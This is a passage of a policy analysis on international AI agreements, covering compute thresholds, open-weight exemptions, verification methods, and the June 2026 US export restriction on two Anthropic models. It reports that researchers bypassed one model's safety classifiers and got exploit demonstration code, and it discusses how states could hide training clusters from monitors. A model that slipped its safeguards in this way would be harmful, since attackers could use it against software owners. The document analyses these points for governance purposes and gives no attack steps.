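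The bureau set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve little. It expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model met the threshold. The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared, but it set no date for a review.

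Published weights were exempt at any size. The bureau said that no known open-weight model had passed 10^26 operations and that the best ones were less powerful than the best closed models. It also cited the economic and social benefits of open weights "for now". The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised that the rule would not "in any way inhibit" publication.

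Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a large model to one Brazilian hospital, and would probably not have got it. But it could have posted the same weights online for anyone to download, including the terrorists the bureau was worried about. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* called publication an "escape hatch" and warned that the rule gave less favoured countries a reason to build open models, probably led by China. Nobody can tell how strong that incentive would have been, because the rule never operated.

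The exemption also did not clearly exclude stolen weights. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the guidelines for approved data centres, which exempted "intentional publication" without specifying whose intention counted. That wording could cover a thief who deliberately posts the weights. An agreement should limit this exemption to publication by the developer, or the controls could stop applying to a model once it leaked.

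### A floor that rises with open models

The entry's threshold could also rise as open-weight models advanced. According to the National Law Review, the entry did not control any model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If a developer published the best open-weight model yet, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would then need no licence. Developers could also add more training to an open-weight model without bringing it under control, because the limit on added training was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the best open model's total, whichever was higher.

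The argument for such a floor is that requiring a licence achieves little if a buyer can download an equally capable model. The floor does automatically what American officials did by hand when they kept raising the limit for computers. But it is based on which models people can get and doesn't account for what they could do with them. If an open-weight model could help a novice make a biological weapon, closed models with the same ability would become easier to export just as the danger became more widespread.

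The floor would also rise quickly, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones in only a few months, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports. The control would therefore only delay access to any particular model's capabilities. That delay helps much less against biological threats than against hacking, because vaccines take longer to prepare than software fixes.

Lawyers described the floor in two ways that would give different results. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says that the exemption covered closed models "less powerful" than the best open-weight one, whereas the National Law Review compares training operations. The bureau observed that closed developers' secret algorithms gave them more capability for the same compute. If the open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26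 might well be more powerful. It would then be exempt under the National Law Review's description but not under the law firm's.

Comparing training operations also lets outsiders move the floor below which models are exempt. A foreign company could publish a model slightly better than any other open one but trained with ten times the compute, and so exempt American models far stronger than its own. The floor could fall if the next leading open model used less compute, which would bring models that companies had already exported freely back under control. Comparing capabilities instead avoids these problems but needs an agreed test, which the compute threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

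On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement decision to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to act on a violation.

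The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repealed the control. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule removed entry 4E091. The control had existed on paper for 22 months but never operated. A government could treat an international definition the same way, by leaving the text in place and telling its officials to ignore it. An agreement should therefore require a party to notify the others if it stops applying any part of the definition.

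### Ways to update a definition

Drafters have four main ways to keep a definition current, and a government that prefers the old definition, or none, can exploit any of them.

| Method | How it updates the definition | How a government can abuse or block it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | The parties have to meet and reconsider the numbers | Attend every meeting and refuse every change |
| Automatic indexing | A formula changes the numbers without a vote | Manipulate what the formula measures, for example by publishing a large model |
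| Technical committee | Specialists revise an annex between summits | Appoint loyalists, withhold test results or demand unanimity |
| Expiry | The definition ends unless the parties renew it | Let it lapse, or demand a concession in return for renewal |

The January 2025 rule also used a simpler form of indexing, a schedule fixed in advance. It let approved data centre companies install more computing power in each country every quarter, with the limit rising eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The bureau set each step about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need, and planned annual reviews for later years. Nobody can manipulate a fixed schedule by publishing a model, but the schedule depends on an accurate forecast. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train would have undermined a similar schedule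 for training compute.

A technical committee can respond to surprises, but it may be slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council can recommend changes to the treaty's lists of chemicals, and these are approved if no party objects within 90 days. The parties did not agree to add the Novichok agents until November 2019, 20 months after the Salisbury attack, and the change took effect the following June. That delay was tolerable because the treaty's general definition already covered Novichok. An AI agreement that relied entirely on a list of test scores would have no general definition to cover what the list missed.

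Agreements among many countries can use majority votes to avoid vetoes. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the decision binds all parties. Voting would not help the United States and China, because neither would accept being outvoted and a vote between two parties that disagree is always a tie. For two parties, the most important choice is what happens to the definition when they disagree. If the old thresholds remain in force, the party that prefers them can refuse to negotiate, but if the definition lapses, the party that wants no controls gains the advantage.

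### Expiry and withdrawal

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how governments might relax or leave an agreement that caps training compute. None of the major arms control and environmental treaties it surveys specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set time limits or let an unhappy party leave.

| Treaty | Duration in the text | Notice to withdraw |
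|---|---|---|
| START, on nuclear weapons | 15 years, then a 5-year extension | 6 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement, on climate change | Unlimited | 1 year, after an initial 3 years |

Finke proposes that an AI agreement last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap, which would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties couldn't agree by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw after "extraordinary events" by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far. In Finke's example, a country outside the agreement starts building one, and members need to be free to respond before it is finished.

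The notice period also limits how much warning the other parties get. Four months is long enough for a training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 H100s, so a government that secretly began one when it gave notice could have a large model almost ready on the day it left. The departing government also decides what qualifies as "extraordinary events." The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea used one to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other parties still don't accept that it was entitled to. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop the most advanced AI.

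Finke warns that with a fixed expiry date, developers who expect no renewal would spend the last months preparing to expand, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press governments. Still, a fixed term makes it easier for a cautious government to sign, because it knows when its obligations will end.

Five years is a sensible term for the agreement, but the compute thresholds in its definition need updating much sooner. At the rates of efficiency improvement discussed earlier, a capability that takes 10^26 operations when the agreement begins would take between about 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 five years later. The thresholds therefore belong in an annex that the parties can change without renegotiating the treaty. Finke suggests that limits based directly on dangerous capabilities might not need conditions for relaxing them, because they would track the risk without a proxy. These limits would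 still need updating, because capability tests also go out of date.

### Sample wording

An exemption for an agreement that requires licences for models with dangerous hacking skills could read:

> No licence is required for (a) reporting a software flaw to the software's owner or maker, or to a body that coordinates repairs, including code that demonstrates the flaw; (b) sharing information or tools to stop an attack or repair its effects, with the consent of the affected system's owner; or (c) hosted access to a model that, with its safeguards in place, scores below the level in Annex A. This exemption does not apply if the supplier knows, or has good reason to believe, that the recipient intends a use forbidden by Article 3.

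Paragraphs (a) and (b) follow the 2017 repair to the intrusion software entries, and (c) adapts the idea behind the encryption note. Paragraph (c) is the weakest, because safeguards that pass a test can fail soon afterwards. Finke describes a 2025 experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards, and none of them defeated the safeguards on all ten test tasks. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A licensing authority should therefore withdraw this exemption from a model as soon as someone shows a reliable way around its safeguards.

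The wording does not exempt published weights. The parties could exempt a model if, when its developer published it, it scored below the level in Annex A with its safeguards removed. This would exempt most open-weight models without letting developers avoid the agreement simply by publishing a model.

A review clause for two parties could read:

> A joint technical committee shall review every test and threshold in Annex A every six months and recommend any changes, with reasons. A recommended change takes effect after 60 days unless a party objects in writing and gives technical reasons. If a party objects, the existing threshold applies for six more months. If the parties still disagree after that, the duty to license under that threshold ends, but the duty to notify continues. The publication, theft or leak of a model's weights does not by itself change a threshold. A party that stops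 applying any part of Annex A shall tell the other within seven days. Annex A expires after five years unless the parties renew it.

Paragraph 3 is a compromise. A government that wanted to end licensing could object to a sensible change and wait six months, but it would still have to report its models, and the other side's licensing duty would end as well. If the parties worry more about each other's unlicensed models than about an outdated threshold, they should keep the old threshold in force instead. In an agreement among many countries, paragraph 2 could require objections from a third of the parties to block an update, so that no government could do so alone.

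## Deciding who applies the definition and on what evidence

A licensing exemption for any model that "scores below the level in Annex A" works only if the parties agree on who measures the score. Finke warns that even when an agreement states a condition unambiguously, the parties may struggle to produce evidence they all trust. Drafters therefore have to choose who decides and ensure that person or body can get the evidence the definition requires.

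### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it must see | Whom the parties must trust | How a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each government for itself | Its own country's models, and whatever its intelligence services learn about the other's | The other government's word, except where intelligence can check it | It may not end; each government acts on its own answer |
| A joint panel of experts | Results and records that both governments release to it | The other side's experts, and the panel's ability to keep secrets | By agreement, or by a default rule in the text |
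| An international secretariat | Records from every party, and sites where something looks wrong | A permanent staff from many countries | The secretariat reports to governments, which choose a response |
| Developers reporting under national law | Their own models and records | The company and its home regulator | In the home country's courts, where the other government has no say |

Governments would most readily accept an arrangement that lets each of them decide which models count as sensitive. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to check on another country without its permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. These can reveal a large data centre or a suspicious purchase of chips, but not how often a model succeeds at a hacking test. Each government would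 also be tempted to judge its own companies' models leniently and its rival's strictly. This bias matters little for an incident channel, where each side reports on its own models, but it could cause a ban to collapse.

A joint panel gives both governments one answer, but it can deadlock if each side has the same number of members. The agreement should therefore set a default for disputed models, based on what it requires for sensitive ones. If it requires notification, the parties could treat a disputed model as sensitive until a second test. If it bans sales, they could allow the model to stay on sale until then.

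*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a secretariat that the United States and China would govern jointly. It would receive authenticated records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access when the evidence suggested a breach. The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that the agency refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and has often learned of them from national intelligence services. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so the Council could not penalise either of them.

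Reporting by developers is the cheapest option and the closest to current practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures from developers and had no independent technical way to check them. One remedy is to embed outside evaluators in the companies. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that no AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with AI companies, and that accept no payment tied to their findings. A foreign government would also want to know that the evaluators were independent of their home government.

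The most practical arrangement for the United States and China is probably for developers to declare their models, national regulators to check the declarations, and a joint panel to hear disputes. In unclear cases, the panel would need a milder response than an accusation of cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: asking for clarification, investigating a specific question, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary pause at the computing site, and imposing partial penalties.

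### Evidence for compute, capability and use

To apply a compute threshold, officials need an inventory of chips and records of the work those chips did. The records have to be nearly complete. If a site performs 10^26 operations and its records account for 90% of them, the unrecorded 10% would be enough to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims that a government must be able to check:

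- The declared work took place as described.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large-scale work.
- The country has no large undeclared clusters.

A cheat will violate whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the cheat will hide a cluster, and the overall chance of detection is about 20%.

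Evaluators applying a capability definition need access to the model itself, with its safeguards off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that evaluators must also confirm they have the right model, because a company could submit a weaker one than it sells. Evaluators could check this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested weights with the weights on the company's servers. Testing the public product instead is easier but less reliable. Baker and colleagues observe that a dishonest provider might recognise the testers from their requests or internet addresses, and that testers learn nothing from public products about models a company or army uses in secret.

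Applying a definition based on use requires records of what people asked the model to do. These are the most sensitive records for ordinary customers, since they may include patients' notes or unpublished software. A host could give its national regulator counts of suspicious requests and let the regulator read a small sample, so no foreign official sees a customer's files.

### Which checks work now

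Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Each could in principle check all four claims, so the system could still work if one layer failed. Their methods are for operations that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and most would not detect someone running one copy of a dangerous model.

| Layer | How it works | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they ran | Research; a capable state could probably defeat today's features |
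| Network taps | Separate devices log data moving between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Research; the strongest version needs redesigned equipment |
| Power and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much work the chips did, and trusted computers re-run samples of it | Research; leaves a sizeable margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Usable now; effectiveness uncertain |
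| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Usable now; effectiveness uncertain |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | In use now; hard for other countries to check |

Features built into chips would show most clearly what the chips did, but such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

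Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can attach them to existing chips and design them purely for security. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one version, in which the inspecting side would capture all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre and keep a time-stamped hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes. If the inspectors later asked about a period, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the hashes. This would help show that the data centre did no undeclared work, but inspectors would still need other tests to judge whether the declared work was allowed.

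Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and the large size of AI projects helps them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With a team of 20, it would be 18%. But a government planning to cheat would choose a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people needed.

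Scher and Thiergart were most confident about physical methods. They judged in 2024 that, given the political will, governments could set up a chip registry, visit declared data centres to count chips, and install security cameras within about a year. They thought secure location tracking on chips was at least two years away. They estimated that a secure processor mounted beside an existing chip would take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. In April 2026, Ansari still classed such processors as needing research. Ansari also cited an estimate that tamper-resistant metering inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

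Software for recognising AI training from power use and network traffic is at an intermediate stage of development. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to hide anything, but found no systematic test against deliberate disguise.

Scher and Thiergart also favour a simpler method that uses existing technology. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer text requests, but the groups couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. But the slow connections might rule out some legitimate work with images or video, and the method's value depends on the compute threshold. A single group of 128 H100s would need about 26 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about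 three months to perform 10^24, the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

### Hidden chips become the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s. Below that size, cooling equipment is a less reliable sign of a data centre. The table shows how many H100s would complete a training run in four months at each threshold, under the same assumptions as before. Its last column uses a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim, which was probably an undercount.

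| Training operations | H100s for a four-month run | Power | What a satellite could see | Data centres using at least that much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 10^25 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Up to 30,000 |
| 10^24 | 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

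Electricity records don't solve the problem, because millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as 100 H100s. The problem will grow as efficiency gains push thresholds down. At the faster rate discussed earlier, 280 H100s could replace 10,000 within two years, and satellites would be unlikely to find them.

Sales records are more useful than satellite images for finding out who has the chips, but less useful for locating them. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres gives the location of only 15%. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million. That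 would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 10,000 chips, or 10,000 clusters of 100.

Lower thresholds weaken the other parts of enforcement less. Inspectors can monitor the chips in a declared data centre however small the banned training run is, and can cut the power as a last resort. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three make the necessary memory. Searching for hidden chips does get harder, because inspectors don't know where to look and smaller sites leave fewer clues. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search only for those sold before the agreement. They therefore have a strong reason to start a registry early, even if negotiations over thresholds take years.

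A cheat could also spread training across many sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections, though nobody knows whether this method can produce models that keep up with the best. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips over searching for data centres.

The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain because it rests on one analysis of satellite images, in which software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that tried to hide a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or whether consumer graphics chips could be used to break the rules.

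Inspectors also have to find violations in time. Daley argues that if they discover a banned run only after the model has been trained and copied, they have provided information but no warning. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that timely detection gets harder during a pause in AI development. The permitted frontier stands still while computing power keeps growing, so a secret project can reach that frontier sooner. A project that would take a year with today's hidden chips would take about six months with twice the computing power. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for just under 19 months. That number depends on the example's assumptions, but it supports writing a schedule for stronger monitoring into a pause agreement from the start.

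### Evidence that reassures also reveals secrets

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also have spied. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both numbers were political judgements about how much risk to accept, and Daley uses the episode to show that technology alone can't determine how much checking is enough.

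Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Daley draws on, argue that arms control is rare because monitoring that would catch cheating can also expose secrets. The same trade-off underlies Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. For example, to check that an AI training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and when they were in use. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a war.

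Daley's central argument is that better monitoring technology can make the problem worse, even if it lets inspectors learn more from less access. AI that detects banned training runs can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A year of reports containing only the words "no violation" might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use, they might reveal when its next model is due. The inspected government must also worry about what future AI could find in stored data, so it releases less. Its rival then becomes less certain and demands more access. Opponents of the agreement in either country can cite the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which again increases the fear of spying.

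Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means designing each check so that the answer about compliance can be separated from all other information. The parties would specify in advance what a monitoring device could reveal beyond that answer, test whether secrets could be extracted from its reports, limit how long anyone kept the data, and let the inspected side audit what information had left the site. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a device that inspectors used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to tell missile types apart by their neutron emissions. The device is a partial precedent for such checks, but AI models have no such physical property to measure.

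Daley doubts that filterability can fully succeed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole agreement against a hostile state. Safeguards on official monitoring also can't control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. Daley therefore expects filterability to slow the cycle of suspicion without ending it. Publishing the tests could also teach evasion, a risk that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges about its own subject. For sensitive tests, Daley would use a panel that both sides trust. The panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they were.

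The argument is convincing for agreements that cap training, because both countries would need close and continuous monitoring. It applies much less to a duty to report accidents, which requires little access. Daley also assumes that both governments want early warning of each other's progress, and concedes that a leader expecting a decisive, lasting advantage would not. Drafters can make the political part of the dispute easier to manage by putting the standard of proof in the text. For example, they could require monitoring with a 90% chance of detecting an undeclared training run of 10^25 operations within 60 days. Opponents could still say that 90% was too low, but they couldn't treat every conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement had failed.

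### Sharing a threshold when the tests are secret

Secrecy also makes capability definitions hard to apply consistently. Two governments can agree that a model is sensitive if it takes over a network in at least three of 20 attempts, but their results won't be comparable if one tests on a well-defended network and the other on a neglected one. Neither will want to show the other its best tests. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States already uses a classified benchmark and in August finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking skills.

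Confidential computing offers a partial solution. One side supplies an encrypted model and the other an encrypted test, and protected hardware runs them together and releases only "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues explain that such a short answer gives little opportunity to steal the model. A model with 400 billion parameters at 16 bits each contains 6.4 trillion bits, while one result reveals at most one bit. A long series of results could still reveal what the model is good at, which may itself be a secret. AISI has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, but two rival states would need much more secure hardware.

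The method also doesn't show the developer's government that a secret test is fair. Each side could give the joint panel a hash of its test before seeing a model, so that it couldn't swap in a harder test for a rival's product. Alternatively, each side could write half of the tasks and reveal a few old ones every year so that the other could judge their difficulty.

Government AI institutes have made some progress on comparing tests. A network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. The UK government announced that the network changed its name in December 2025 to emphasise measurement, with Britain as coordinator. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* covers two of the network's exercises, one on testing models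 in different languages and one on testing AI agents.

In July 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers choosing a test, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. This would help two institutes work out why they gave the same model different scores. Canada's institute separately proposed "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish the purpose and method of a test but withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons.

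The guide covers how to test, but governments would still have to agree on what score makes a model sensitive. The network's members are mostly allies, but even they have national aims. CAISI (2026), the American institute, said it would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. Working with China would be harder, but Daley points to a similar effort in which an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later used to verify the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing, which could begin unofficially or in each country separately.

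Governments could start with open-weight models, which they can download without asking a company for its secrets. Suppose American and Chinese institutes each run their own secret tests on the same 50 models, label five as sensitive and exchange only the labels. Even if the tests were unrelated, the labels would match for about 41 of the 50 models by chance, because neither institute would label most of them sensitive. The institutes should therefore count how many models both labeled sensitive. Unrelated tests would produce at least one such model in only about four exercises out of ten. If four of the five matched, the governments would have good evidence that their tests measured much the same thing, without either side revealing a question.

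## How the United States designated two models in June 2026

In early June 2026 the US government created a procedure for labelling general-purpose models sensitive. Ten days later it used a different procedure to restrict two models that Anthropic had just released. Within hours nobody could use either model, and the shutdown lasted 18 days. The episode gives negotiators a detailed record of what happens when a government applies such a label to a product already on general sale.

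Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking skills and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence service, makes that decision after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. The label is partly meant to help defenders, since the order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate.

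Taking part in the scheme is voluntary, and under Section 3(c) nothing in it authorises mandatory licences or permits for new models. Officials had 60 days to set up the benchmark, so the Commerce Department had no finished threshold to apply when it acted on 12 June.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so they have the same abilities. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests or answers that might help an attacker. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless.

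Fable 5 was safe to sell to the public only if its safeguards worked, and researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass them. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The report alarmed officials, and Fable 5 became a controlled item three days after its release.

The weakness was real, but Anthropic's tests suggest that it exposed little. The company found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic was judging its own product, but Freifeld reported for Reuters that more than 80 security executives and experts publicly supported its position within two days.

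### Eighteen days offline

| Date | Government or company action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both | On general sale | Open to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for access by any foreign person | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5 | Still off | Back for some US organisations |
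| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Back on sale the next day | No licence needed, but Anthropic still limits access |

Officials and Anthropic describe the days before the order differently. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts could be true if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report.

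Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as a private letter. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, Americans included.

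The exemption of 26 June first restored access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which let organisations on an attached list use the model, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the danger depends on the user, because a vetted power company with Mythos 5 may be a smaller risk than an anonymous customer with Fable 5. But the exemption means that the government changed its test of sensitivity within two weeks, from a rule about two products to a rule about who was using one of them. Lutnick could also change the list "at any time".

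Sources disagree about what remained restricted in July. S&P Global (2026) calls the reversal partial, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The letters show that the legal restrictions ended on 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the statement that a licence was "no longer required" for either. After that, Anthropic's own policy limited access to Mythos 5, and the company was relaxing that policy in coordination with the government.

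Foreign customers may have noticed little difference when the licence requirement was lifted. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June, and the order took it away days later. Techzine reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only after months of negotiation, and without the newer version 5.1. A government can therefore formally lift a label while a company, knowing the label could return, keeps asking officials whom it may serve. According to Spencer Fane, the 30 June letter reserved the department's right to reimpose the licence "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke three commitments: to look for and fix security risks, to work with officials on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity.

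### The legal grounds

The 12 June order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for exports that previously didn't require one. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

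One legal authority is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach "military-intelligence" uses or users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The two grounds for the order have different limits. The emerging-technology section isn't tied to particular countries, but it requires interagency review and public notice. Four members of Congress from both parties pointed this out in a letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Representative Sam Liccardo (2026), and asked whether the department had followed that process. The military-intelligence regulation allows a private letter with immediate effect, but it covers particular uses in particular countries.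 The order combined the section's breadth with the regulation's speed. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told Congress that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences.

The order also depended on treating hosted access as an export. The model weights never left Anthropic's servers, so a foreign customer received only the models' answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

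| Controlled item | Who would be affected | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign staff at Anthropic who work with them | Clear, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who ask for help with attacks | Arguable, if an answer is information needed to build a controlled item |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, because export law has not traditionally covered online software |

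The letter took the broadest option, controlling the two models by name and treating a foreign person's access to them as a "release" of technology. American law already counts some releases inside the country as exports. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a Russian colleague has exported it to Russia. The question is whether giving a customer a model's answers is like showing someone the code.

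The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to Fable probably isn't an export. A user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and in 2016 the department wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release. Mayer Brown adds that the department gave three opinions between 2009 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that all three were still on its website. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access.

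The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory may eventually obtain much of the technology by training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But the Harvard essay points to a close parallel in ordinary software. With enough work, a skilled programmer can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules on releases inside the United States expressly exclude that version. Distillation would also better justify limiting customers who send millions of suspicious requests than cutting off someone who sends ten.

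### From a few countries to every user

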